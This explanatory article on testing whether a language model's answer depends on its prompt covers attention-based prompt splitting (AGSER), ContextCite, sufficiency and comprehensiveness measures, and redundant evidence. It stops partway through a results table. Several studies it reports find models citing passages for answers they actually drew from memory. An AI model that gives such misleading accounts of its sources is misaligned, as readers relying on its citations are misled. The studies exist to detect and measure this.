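# Testing whether a language model's answer depends on its input by splitting the prompt into salient and non-salient parts

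## Grounded answers, remembered answers and correct answers

A split-and-rerun test checks whether a language model's answer depends on its input text. The tester ranks the parts of the input by how much weight the model appears to give them, runs the model again on only the higher-ranked parts or only the lower-ranked parts, and compares the new answers with the first. Researchers use these tests to look for wrong answers and to identify the text an answer is based on.

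*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why grounded answers need to be distinguished from remembered ones. A model is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and given a document stating that the capital is Berlin. It answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The model may have taken the name from the document, or it may have recalled the name from training and then cited the document because the two agreed. The output is the same either way, so the answer alone doesn't show which happened. The difference hardly matters in this example, but it matters a good deal in law or medicine, where the documents are complex and a reader may rely heavily on the citation.

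### What the model receives and what it has learned

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often a single token, while a rare name may take several. The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far.

The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to answer: instructions, the question and any supplied text. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) separates the query, which is the question, from the context, which is the text supplied as evidence. Many prompts have no context. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages and places them in the prompt for the model to answer from.

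Parametric memory is what a model can state without being given it in the prompt. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, and these hold whatever the model retains of its training text. The model keeps no list of facts with their sources, which is one reason a remembered answer looks like any other.

Attention is the mechanism that carries information between tokens. In each layer of the network, every token receives a weighted mixture of information from itself and the tokens before it, and the weights add up to one. A large weight means that a token contributed much to the mixture at that point, but the answer may not depend on that token, so it is safer to treat the weight as an estimate of the token's influence on the answer. A salience score is any number that estimates this influence for a token or passage, whether it comes from attention or another measure.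 The tokens or passages with the highest scores make up the salient part of the prompt.

Recalling facts and keeping to a supplied document are separate abilities, and a model can rank much higher on one than on the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored fifteen models on both. OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth at recalling facts but fourteenth at keeping to a document, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked ninth at recall and second at keeping to a document. The document score doesn't show whether a sentence came from the document or from memory. Judge models check whether the response agrees with the document, so a remembered sentence passes if the document contains the same fact.

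### True, supported and caused

An answer can be true, supported by the supplied text, and caused by that text. These are three different properties, but people often use words such as "grounded" or "faithful" without separating them. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports a statement and contributive if it helped to produce it. The usual test for support, which the paper takes from earlier work, is whether a person would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. Anyone with the text and the answer can apply this test, but testing for cause also requires the model, because someone has to change the text and see whether the answer changes.

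Each property can hold without the other two. For example, one model's answer about the Seljuk Empire was true but was neither supported by the passages it cited nor taken from them. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took questions that a model had answered with the help of retrieved passages, replaced a date throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. The edited passages gave 1866 as the empire's founding date, but the model still gave the correct date, 1037, and cited two of the passages for it.

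An answer can be supported by the input without being correct or depending on the input. In *Attention-guided Self-reflection for Zero-shot Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model for the author and year of the book *Who Moved My Cheese?* without supplying a passage. The model named the right author but gave the year as 1996 instead of 1998. If a search system had fetched a web page with the same wrong year, the page would have supported the answer, but the answer would still have been false, and removing the page would not have changed it.

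When an answer is caused by the input but not supported by it, the model has misread the input. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the regulator rejected it. If the model wrote "rejected" because it misread that sentence, then the article caused a statement that it contradicts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give misreadings as a reason to trace causes, because tracing the cause leads to the sentence the model misread, even when a search for supporting text finds nothing.

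For these tests, a grounded answer is one that the supplied text supports and that the model produced because of that text. This matches the definition of a faithful citation that Wallat and colleagues propose, in which the cited document must both support the statement and have a causal effect on it. A grounded answer can be false, as in another of the edited examples from Abbas and colleagues, where the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967 and the model answered that it came out on June 29, 1967.

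A passage can support a claim that the model actually produced from memory. Abbas and colleagues tested six open models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters. Of the claims they could check, they attributed between 1.2% and 15.7% to memory rather than to the passages. Citations were little help in finding the remembered claims, because in the four larger models between 89% and 100% of them carried a citation, about the same as for claims taken from the passages.

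Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, showed that copying a few words of a model's answer into another passage can change which passage the model cites. Their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer into another passage in the prompt, the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. On one set of questions about Wikipedia material, this happened for 52 of 371 claims. The experiment doesn't establish where the model got the name, since the Ledger article was in the prompt both times, but it does show that a citation is poor evidence of where an answer came from.

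### Measuring detectors and defining errors

Researchers usually grade a detector of bad answers by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some papers, including Liu and colleagues', call it AUC. The measure works for any two classes, and Abbas and colleagues used it to test whether a detector can tell remembered claims from claims taken from the passages.

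The standard check for support, a smaller model that judges whether one text implies another, did no better than guessing at this on any of the six models. Abbas and colleagues attribute the failure to the structure of the problem, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. That explanation fits ordinary use, where the remembered answer and the passage mostly agree, better than it fits their own experiment, where the edited passages no longer contained the remembered values. A better checker ought to have caught at least some of those conflicts.

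Their best detectors compared the model's predictions with and without the passages, at the exact token in dispute, and reached an average AUROC of about 0.79. Even these mostly detected whether the model could have produced the fact without the passages, rather than whether it did. A model can have a fact in memory and still answer from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models tested, could supply the original value with no passage for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passage in 191 of those cases.

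The word "hallucination" carries the same ambiguity. It can mean a statement that is false about the world, or a statement that departs from the supplied text. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two meanings out as rules for marking an answer against a reference:

- Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is a hallucination if at least one of its claims does not follow from the reference.
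- Under the factual rule, it is a hallucination if at least one claim contradicts the reference, or is a specific, checkable claim that is false.

Suppose the reference answer is "Berlin" and a model writes "Berlin, which lies on the river Spree". Under the faithfulness rule, this is a hallucination because the reference does not mention a river, but under the factual rule it is not, because the addition is true. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers by the factual rule and then asked several language models to label the same answers. For most pairings of judge and answering model, the judge's labels were closer to the human labels when its instructions were based on the factual rule rather than on faithfulness. A detector's AUROC thus depends partly on which rule produced the labels. Liu and colleagues use "hallucination" for answers that are factually wrong.

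### The idea of the test and its naive reading

The tester keeps what the model weighted most, or removes it, and sees whether the answer survives. Liu and colleagues built the clearest example, a method called AGSER, which uses attention to divide the prompt. They expect a sound answer to survive when the model receives only the salient part, because that part holds the main information. They expect the same answer to collapse when the model receives only the rest. With a hallucination they expect the opposite tendency: the salient part often yields a new answer, and the leftovers sometimes yield the old one. Put as simply as possible, the reading is this:

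| Text the model receives | The answer survives | The answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Salient part only | The answer rests on the important words; trust it | The answer had no firm basis; suspect it |
| Non-salient part only | The answer did not need the important words; suspect it | The important words were doing the work; trust it |

One of their examples fits the table well. Asked who wrote *My Cat Spit McGee* and when, a model answered "Mark P. O. Morford, in 2002". The correct answer is Willie Morris, in 1999. Given only the salient part of the question, which included the title, the model gave a different wrong author and year. The remainder was "Who is the of the what year was it", which names no book. The model repeated its original answer exactly when given only those words, so that answer did not come from the title.

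A naive reader goes further and infers that the input produced the surviving answer, which is therefore grounded. The experiments with labelled errors, deleted keywords and altered evidence all bear on whether that inference is sound. This depends partly on what the tester has split.

### Splitting a question and splitting a document

AGSER, as Liu and colleagues tested it, splits a bare question. Asked for the author and year of *Dreamcatcher*, the model correctly answered "Stephen King, in 2001". The salient part, "author book Dreamcatcher, year it published?", produced the same answer, and the remainder produced a different writer's name. By the table, this is an ideal result. But the prompt contained no passage about Stephen King, so the model can only have drawn his name from parametric memory. The title cued that recall, even after some small words were removed. Because a bare question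 supplies no context the model could use instead of memory, such a test can measure only how firmly the model's recall is tied to particular words in the question.

Other tests leave the question whole and split a supplied document. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, divides the context into sentences and runs the model many times with random sets of sentences missing. It records how probable the original answer remains in each run and uses this to estimate how much each sentence contributed. In one example with 98 sentences about Antarctica, ContextCite used 32 runs to identify two sentences as mainly responsible for the answer. If the model had relied on its training instead, removing sentences should have made little difference, and no sentence should have scored high. The answer could come from the document or from training, and the tester can remove the document while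 leaving the question complete.

Only this second design directly tests whether an answer came from the context or from memory, and it also needs suitable questions. If the model can answer without the document, its answer may stay the same after every deletion, even if it originally used the document. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) calls high accuracy on questions asked without context "knowledge leakage". Its remedy is to require low accuracy without the documents and high accuracy with the right ones. Without such a check, high scores can mislead. In a competition on scientific questions, *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) found that frontier models generally came closer to the reference answers than more tightly constrained systems did, and attributed the advantage to parametric memory rather than the retrieved text.

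## The split-and-rerun procedure, step by step

AGSER gives each answer a single score, and a low score marks the answer as a probable hallucination. Liu and colleagues compute the score in five steps:

1. Run the model on the full question and keep the answer.
2. Score each token of the question by its contribution, through attention, to the question's last token.
3. Put the highest-scoring two thirds of the tokens into one shortened question and the rest into another, keeping the original order.
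4. Run the model on each shortened question.
5. Measure how similar each new answer is to the original, then subtract the similarity for the non-salient part from the similarity for the salient part.

The method needs no labelled examples and no second model.

### Scoring the tokens

Inside the model, each token is a vector, a list of numbers that every layer updates. A layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Let X be the table of vectors entering a layer, with one row per token. Each head computes an attention matrix:

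A = softmax((X W_Q)(X W_K)ᵀ / √d_h)

W_Q and W_K are learned matrices, and d_h is the length of the vectors they produce. The product compares the tokens with one another, and softmax turns each row of results into attention weights. A(i, j) is the weight of token j in the mixture that token i receives. Liu and colleagues print a different divisor, √(d_h/H), where H is the number of heads. This looks like a slip. If they took the weights from the models' own calculations, it makes no difference.

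A large weight adds little if the vector it multiplies is very small, so the score takes the vector into account too. The contribution of token j to token i is a sum over the heads:

a(i, j) = Σ_h A_h(i, j) · x_j W_V,h W_O,h

x_j is token j's vector, and W_V and W_O are two more learned matrices that convert this vector into what the head passes on. If the question has M tokens, the score of token i in this layer is a(M, i), its contribution to the last token. The model processes tokens from left to right, so only the last token can draw on the whole question. Liu and colleagues then average the score over all layers, which gave the best overall results in their tests.

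These equations don't specify how to turn the contribution a(M, i), a vector with thousands of entries, into the one number per token that a ranking needs. The natural choice is the vector's length, but the order of operations matters. If the tester averages vectors from different layers before measuring the length, they can partly cancel out.

The scores are also complete before the model starts its answer, so if the model gave two different answers to the same question, AGSER would split the question the same way for both. The method therefore assumes that the words the model drew on while reading the question are the words that determined the answer.

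### Comparing the answers

AGSER measures answer stability with Rouge-L, which counts shared words. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced it for grading automatic summaries against human ones. It relies on the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts, which is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of this series by the length of the reference text gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the new text gives precision. With equal weight on the two, the combined score for texts of m and n words is:

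Rouge-L = 2 · LCS / (m + n)

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no word in common score 0. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" shares three words with it in order and scores 0.75, while "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5. *ROUGE score*, the PyPI page for Google's implementation, says that some other Python implementations give different results from the original program.

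Liu and colleagues call the similarity for the salient part r_att and the similarity for the non-salient part r_non_att. The final score is:

r = λ · r_att − r_non_att

The constant λ sets the relative weight of the two parts. Liu and colleagues use λ = 1, so r runs from −1 to 1. They set no cut-off below which an answer counts as a hallucination, because AUROC depends only on how the answers rank. Flagging individual answers would require choosing a cut-off.

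Two questions from the paper's Books dataset, which asks for the author and year of a book, come out at opposite ends of the scale:

| | *Dreamcatcher* | *Final Stand* |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Stephen King, in 2001 | Helen Myers, in 2002 |
| Original answer | Stephen King, in 2001 | Mark P. O. Morford |
| Salient part | author book Dreamcatcher, year it published? | author of book Final Stand, what year it published? |
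| Answer to it | Stephen King, in 2001 | Michael Stephenson, in 2007 |
| Non-salient part | Who is the of the what was | Who is the the was |
| Answer to it | Carlo D'Este | Mark P. O. Morford |
| r_att | 1 | 0 |
| r_non_att | 0 | 1 |
| r | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

Scores between the extremes are harder to interpret. With λ = 1, an answer that stays the same in both reruns scores 1 − 1 = 0, but so does an answer that changes in both. A different λ would separate these cases. With λ = 2, for example, the first scores 1 and the second still scores 0. Liu and colleagues found that detection was fairly stable as λ varied, but got somewhat worse when either part dominated the score.

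The names in the table suggest that some of the surviving answers came from sample question-and-answer pairs in the prompt. The Books dataset comes from *InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024), which put such pairs at the start of its prompts. The first two pairs it lists from the dataset name Mark P. O. Morford, who wrote *Classical Mythology*, and Carlo D'Este, who wrote *Decision in Normandy*. In five of the eight worked examples that Liu and colleagues print, the model returns one of these two names for the non-salient part. Their printed template contains no sample pairs, but it includes an instruction to answer "the last question", which suggests that other questions came before it.

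The prompt may therefore have included these pairs, and the model may have copied a name from them when the question gave no clue to the answer. This is an inference that neither paper states. If it is correct, the repeated answer for *Final Stand* came from the prompt, but from a part that AGSER does not split.

### Why the two parts should behave differently

Earlier research linked a model's attention to key words in a question, such as names, with the accuracy of its answer, so Liu and colleagues expect the salient part to be enough to reproduce a sound answer. They think a hallucinated answer is less settled, so a change of wording is more likely to produce a different one. They compare the model to a reader who is asked to reconsider an answer, rereads the key passages and may change it.

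This is close to the reasoning behind resampling, which involves asking a model the same question several times and treating disagreement among the answers as a warning sign. Resampling relies on chance to vary the answers, and it fails when the model is confident in a mistake. Yehuda and colleagues found that, for many hallucinations, the new samples from SelfCheckGPT, a resampling method, repeated the original mistake. AGSER varies the question instead. That may change some answers that stay the same under resampling, although a firmly memorised error can survive both methods.

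The argument about the non-salient part is less complete. A sound answer should disappear because almost nothing important remains in the prompt. Liu and colleagues give no comparable reason why a wrong answer should survive, and they note that only a small portion of wrong answers do. The model may copy those answers from the sample pairs, or it may give a stock name whenever it doesn't recognise the book.

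### The cost

AGSER runs the model three times, once on the full question and once on each part. The two parts together contain as many tokens as the original question, so the model processes the question text only twice in total. Liu and colleagues compare this with five runs each for the methods SelfCheckGPT, INSIDE and InterrogateLLM.

The comparison probably understates how much computation AGSER saves. AGSER's three runs include the one that produces the original answer, while the five runs it is compared with appear to exclude it, so AGSER would add two runs rather than five. The gap may be wider for InterrogateLLM, which has a model reconstruct the question from the answer and checks whether the reconstructions match. Liu and colleagues used the version that combines three models. In Yehuda and colleagues' set-up, each model makes five attempts, for 15 reconstructions per answer.

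### The choices behind any such test

AGSER is one of many possible versions of the split-and-rerun test. Each version requires choosing how to measure salience, how large to make the salient part, what unit of text to cut, and how to remove text, generate answers and compare them. Each choice can change the result for the same model and question.

Attention needs the least extra computation of the salience measures, because the model already computes it during the first run, but there are several ways to turn it into a score. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) warns that naive extraction may hide meaningful patterns, and tries alternatives. One averages the attention from each new answer token to all earlier tokens, including the prompt, so it tracks attention throughout generation. Another, attention rollout, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace indirect routes between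 tokens. Suppose the last token attends to a second token with weight 0.5, and one layer earlier the second token attended to a third with weight 0.4. Rollout adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the third token's score for this route, whereas AGSER's average counts only direct contributions to the last token.

Another option is to use gradients, which estimate how much a small change to a token's vector would alter the probability of the answer. The score is specific to that answer, but computing it requires an extra backward pass through the network. Trial removals test most directly what the tester wants to know, which is what happens when a piece of text is missing. However, they take many runs (ContextCite used 32 on its Antarctica document), and those runs already show much of what the final rerun would.

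If the salient part contains nearly the whole question, right and wrong answers will both tend to stay the same, and if it contains very little, both will tend to change. Liu and colleagues found that detection generally improved as they kept more tokens, though in some cases it declined slightly at three quarters. Their two-thirds setting gives the salient part twice as many tokens as the remainder, so its answers would probably be more stable even if the split were random. A tester can check for this by comparing the result with random splits of the same sizes. A fixed fraction makes little sense for a long document, because two thirds of the Antarctica document would be about 65 sentences, although the answer depended mainly on two.

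Splitting a prompt by token can break words apart. One of Liu and colleagues' questions concerned *After the Ball*, a book whose subtitle contains the words "America", "Conquer" and "Gays". The split divided the last two words, and the salient part contained the string "Americaquerays". In another question, the non-salient part cut a title off at "Secrets of St", and the model's answer began "Mary's Hospital", apparently completing the name of a saint instead of naming an author.

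Splitting by phrase keeps names whole, and splitting by sentence keeps the text readable, but a one-sentence question can't be split by sentence. Larger units also give a less precise result, since a sentence may matter because of a single date in it. If the scores are for tokens, the tester must combine them for each unit. Adding them favours long sentences, while averaging them can hide one important word among many unimportant ones.

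AGSER deletes the unwanted tokens and closes the gap. This works with any model, but it brings together words that were apart and often leaves an ungrammatical question. Masking keeps the gap. A tester can put a placeholder in each empty position, but the model processes the placeholder as text, so it may affect the answer. With access to the model's code, the tester can instead block attention to the unwanted tokens while the others keep their positions. A third method replaces each unwanted token's vector with a neutral one, such as the average over the vocabulary. This preserves the length and positions, but such a vector may never have appeared in training. With all three methods, the answer may change because the input has become unusual, even if the missing words were unimportant.

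A model can also change its answer when the prompt stays the same. At each step it gives every possible next token a raw score z, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how these scores become probabilities:

P_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

If only two tokens were possible, with raw scores of 2 and 1, a model sampling at T = 1 would pick the second about 27% of the time. At T = 0.1, it would pick the second about once in 22,000 times. Greedy decoding removes chance by always taking the most probable token. This suits a split-and-rerun test because a changed answer then reflects the changed prompt. However, when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift in probability can still flip the answer. With sampling, the tester should first rerun the full question several times to see how often the answer changes when the prompt doesn't. Liu and colleagues fixed the random seed, the starting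 point for the computer's random choices, and reported a single run. A fixed seed makes the experiment repeatable, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between two answers is due to chance.

The last choice is how to compare the answers. Counting shared words is fast, but it can miss a changed fact and penalise a change in phrasing. Rouge-L gives "Stephen King, in 2001" and "Stephen King, in 2002" a score of 0.75, although they can't both be right. It gives "Stephen King, in 2001" and "It was published in 2001 by Stephen King" only 0.33, although they agree.

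*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured this problem in a related use of Rouge-L, where answers are labelled right or wrong by their overlap with a reference answer. Three people judged each of 200 answers. Of the answers Rouge-L marked wrong, the human judges agreed that about 40% were wrong, compared with 74% for a language model acting as judge. The gap is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed. The weaknesses the study identifies (sensitivity to length, failure to recognise equivalent wording and credit for accidental matches) apply equally when both texts come from the same model.

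A judge model can compare meanings, but it adds another run and another source of error. Embeddings take less compute. A separate model turns each text into a vector, and the angle between the vectors indicates how similar the texts are. Yehuda and colleagues compare questions this way, but two short answers that differ only in a year may still have similar vectors.

The tester can avoid comparing texts by measuring how likely the original answer remains after the prompt changes, as in ContextCite. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the missing text supported the answer, even though greedy decoding might produce the same words both times. This method requires the model's probability for each token of the answer, which some commercial services do not provide.

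### Access to the model's internals

A company that offers a model over the internet normally returns the text and perhaps some token probabilities, but not intermediate results such as attention weights, so an outside tester has no weights to rank. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation of AGSER, which works on open models that the tester can download and run, but not on closed ones. Gradients and neutral vectors also require access to the model's internals. The tester can still measure salience in a closed model by trial removals, which require only changing the prompt and reading the result.

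Even with an open model, the tester may not be able to read the attention scores directly, because widely used fast software such as FlashAttention works through the attention matrices in blocks and doesn't store them. The tester must then use slower code or compute the required rows separately. AGSER needs only the last row of each matrix. Llama2-7b, one of the four models that Liu and colleagues tested, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so for a prompt of 4,000 tokens, AGSER needs about four million of the roughly 16 billion entries in its attention matrices. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) describes a related method that collects summary figures about attention with little extra computation. The aim is to make detection efficient enough to check every response of a retrieval system.

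## What a stable or changed answer does and does not imply

However a tester splits the prompt, the test shows whether the model gives the same answer when it sees only the salient part, and whether it does so when it sees only the rest. Each observation corresponds to a measure from earlier research on explaining text classifiers, and each has more than one explanation.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

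DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) expressed both observations as formulas in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the text that justifies each label, such as the phrases that make a film review negative. Researchers use it to check whether the text an explanation singles out influenced the model's prediction.

Let x be the whole input, s the selected part and x∖s the remainder, and let m be the probability that the model gives to its original answer. The two measures are:

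comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖s)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(s)

Suppose the answer's probability is 0.90 with the whole input, 0.30 without the selected part and 0.85 with the selected part alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.60, so removing the selected part took away most of the answer's probability. Sufficiency is 0.05 and, confusingly, a low score means that the selected part is sufficient. A negative comprehensiveness means that removing the selected part made the answer more probable, even though that part was selected as the justification for it.

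AGSER's two similarities correspond to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but they are measured on the written answer. The original answer has a similarity of 1 to itself, so 1 − r_att is the loss from keeping only the salient part (sufficiency), and 1 − r_non_att is the loss from removing it (comprehensiveness). Subtracting sufficiency, m(x) − m(s), from comprehensiveness, m(x) − m(x∖s), leaves m(s) − m(x∖s), which has the same form as AGSER's final score, r_att − r_non_att. AGSER's version is coarser because an answer's wording can stay the same while its probability falls.

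DeYoung and colleagues use these numbers to judge whether an explanation selected the right text. They take the model's prediction as given, so if removing the selected text changes the prediction little, they count the selection as wrong. Liu and colleagues instead take the selection as given and judge the answer. If the answer stays the same after the salient part is removed, it may not depend on the prompt, or attention may have ranked the wrong tokens highest.

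### The four outcomes

Together, the two observations give four possible outcomes:

| Salient part alone | Non-salient part alone | Tempting conclusion | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | Different answer | The answer came from the salient text | The salient text cued a memory, or the rest no longer contained a readable question |
| Same answer | Same answer | The model ignored the prompt and answered from memory | Both parts contain the evidence |
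| Different answer | Different answer | The model was guessing | The answer needs facts from both parts, or the split damaged both prompts |
| Different answer | Same answer | The answer had no proper basis | The ranking put the evidence in the wrong part, or the salient part was too short |

AGSER gives its lowest scores to wrong answers that stay nearly the same when the model receives only the non-salient part, but such answers were rare in a pilot that Liu and colleagues ran with Llama2-7b on the Books questions. Only 0.3% of wrong answers had a similarity of 0.75 or more to the new answer, and every right answer had a similarity below 0.25.

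Among the wrong answers, 75% had a similarity below 0.25 to the answer the model gave from the salient part alone, and 85% to the answer it gave from the rest alone, so at least 59% must have changed almost completely in both reruns. Most of the right answers (59%) had a similarity of at least 0.75 to the answer from the salient part. The pilot therefore mainly separated answers that stayed similar when the model saw only the salient part from answers that changed in both reruns.

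A model's answer can change when the model sees only the salient part of the prompt, and stay the same when that part is removed, even if nothing is wrong with the answer. One ERASER dataset asks whether one sentence follows from another, and DeYoung and colleagues' classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on it. Keeping only the tokens with the most attention lowered the probability of its predictions by 0.583 on average, while removing those tokens lowered it by only 0.105. Randomly chosen tokens gave similar drops of 0.487 and 0.081. The main reason is probably that the selections were so small. DeYoung and colleagues averaged over selections of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, and the texts were so short that most selections held only a few tokens.

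### Redundant evidence and joint evidence

Suppose someone asks a model when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened and supplies two sentences, "The bridge opened in 1932" and "Traffic has crossed it since 1932". The model also remembers the year. In a second case, two similar sentences describe an obscure bridge that the model knows nothing about. In a third, the question is what share of a company's revenue was profit. One sentence gives the revenue and the other gives the profit. With invented probabilities for the correct answer, the cases might look like this:

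| Text supplied | Famous bridge: stated twice and remembered | Obscure bridge: stated twice, not remembered | Profit share: two facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Either sentence alone | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Neither sentence | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

For the famous bridge, removing one sentence lowers the score by 0.01 and removing both lowers it by 0.02. The model may still have copied the year from the first sentence, and may use its memory only when the text is missing, even though such small drops suggest that the text made no difference.

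For the obscure bridge, removing either sentence alone again causes a drop of only 0.01, but removing both causes a drop of 0.96. A tester who removes one sentence at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. For the profit share, removing either sentence causes a drop of 0.95, so each seems to account for the whole answer, although neither can produce it alone.

If a split puts one sentence in each part and leaves the question whole, the answer about the obscure bridge stays the same in both reruns, while the answer about the profit share changes in both. A score like AGSER's, with λ = 1, is 0 for both answers.

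Averaging over many deletions solves part of this problem. In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) rank sentences so that a system can drop the less useful ones before a language model reads the rest. They found that removing one sentence at a time gives duplicated sentences scores near zero. They instead use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages the gain from adding a sentence over every possible order in which the sentences could be added.

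The Shapley value averages a sentence's contribution over every order in which the sentences can be added, and two sentences have only two orders. A sentence about the obscure bridge contributes 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.95 if added first and 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01 if added second, which averages 0.48, so it receives credit even though the other sentence duplicates it. A sentence about the company contributes 0.01 if added first and 0.95 if added second, which also averages 0.48. The Shapley value alone therefore doesn't show whether either sentence is enough or both are needed. Each sentence about the famous bridge gets 0.01 because the model can answer without either.

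The exact calculation also requires a score for every subset of sentences, or 1,024 scores for ten sentences and over a million for twenty. Chen and colleagues instead sample 50 random orders and score the subsets with a small trained network. Their values therefore estimate how useful a sentence is rather than how much a particular language model relied on it.

Real documents often state the same fact in more than one place. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines questions about long documents with charts and tables. One question asks for the largest percentage of voters who said a campaign was dirtier than earlier ones. The answer, 92%, appears on pages 7 and 34, each time in both a chart and the text. In the paper's main sample, about a fifth of the questions had a required fact repeated outside the place the benchmark marks as the evidence. For financial reports,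 the share was just over half.

Yuan and colleagues then masked evidence and asked the questions again. They gave four models six pages each, always including a copy of the evidence, and counted only the questions each model had answered correctly before masking, 25 to 32 per model. When they masked only the marked evidence, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct. When they also masked every other known copy, 20% to 53% stayed correct, some because the value was still visible in a picture or logo. Memory explains little of the result, since three models answered almost none of the questions without the document and the fourth, GPT-6.1 Sol, answered about 9%. The samples are small, but the effect was large in all four models.

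Copies also affect methods that remove many random sets of sentences. ContextCite fits a linear model, which adds up a separate effect for each source, so it divides the credit among the copies. In the same experiment, the marked block scored about a third as high as marked blocks whose fact had no copy.

### Context and memory as two sufficient causes

Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time and shatter it. On the counterfactual account of causation, which David Lewis formalised, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so by this test the shattering depends on neither.

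In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's rock would have broken it if Suzy had not thrown hers.

When a passage agrees with the model's memory, the model may combine the two. It may also copy from the passage and use memory only when the passage is missing, or it may answer from memory without using the passage.

No deletion test alone can separate these possibilities. One model might copy the year from a passage if the passage states it and otherwise give the year it learned in training, while another always gives the year it learned. If the passage says 1932 and both models learned 1932, both answer "1932" with the whole passage, any part of it or none of it. A passage with a different year would separate them, because only the copying model would change its answer.

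Probabilities help a little, since a passage may make a model more confident in something it already knows. Mueller, who writes about the components inside a network, notes that several causes of one effect often add up, so each has a measurable effect. At the time, researchers had found preemption inside large language models, where some components take over when others are disabled, but not simultaneous overdetermination. Even so, a rise in probability shows only that the passage can add support, not where the model got the answer.

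Results from Abbas and colleagues suggest that this problem arises in practice. In 140 cases, about a quarter of the records for Qwen2.5-14B, the model reported the false value from the edited passages but also stated the value it remembered and objected that the source seemed wrong. If the researchers had deleted the original passages instead, the model could probably have given the original values from memory, and a naive tester would have concluded that it never used the passages. Reporting an edited value shows that a passage can shape the answer even when the model remembers the fact, but it doesn't prove that the model had copied the original value from the passage.

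Another method, leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time and measures how far the answer's probability falls. Its AUROC for separating remembered claims from claims taken from the passages ranged from 0.541 to 0.667 across the six models, so on some of them it was little better than guessing.

Instead of comparing answers, a tester could examine the model's internal state. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can use that state to predict whether an answer came from the context or the model's memory, even when the two agree.

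It is hard to know what a stable or changed answer shows. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four models factual questions, such as the capital of France, with either a supporting document or an irrelevant one. The models answered "Paris" in both cases. When asked for their source, they named the document if it was the supporting one, and their own knowledge if it was irrelevant.

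Afendulev and colleagues then edited the model's stored internal state after it answered but before asking it about the source. They included only runs in which the unedited model had given the expected answer and source. Removing or replacing the stored state for the document never changed the reported source. Copying in the stored state for the question and answer from a run with the same words but a different document made every reported source match that run's. The report therefore depends on a trace that the model left while answering. But this trace may record only that a supporting document was available, not that the model used it.

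Changing a model's answer by editing its internal state also doesn't show that the unedited model relies on the edited representation. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) makes this point about representations that researchers can use to predict or steer whether a model answers from context or memory.

### Redundancy with the answer held fixed

Redundancy also changes the salience scores that determine the split. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and questions from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD. They divided each prompt into units, such as instructions, passages and the question. They then duplicated, paraphrased or reordered units and kept only cases where the model's output stayed the same.

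If the model gives the same answer after a reordering, a change in the scores could still come from the model, which may have used a different copy of the same fact. The claim that any such change must come from the scoring method is therefore too strong.

The study compares attention and the removal of each unit with a new score called RISE. RISE credits a unit only for information about the output T that the rest of the prompt does not contain. In the notation of information theory, where I(A; B | C) is the information that A gives about B when C is already known, the score of unit C_i is:

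RISE(C_i) = I(C_i; T | other units) / Σ_j I(C_j; T | other units)

The main results were:

| Measure | Attention | Removing each unit | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
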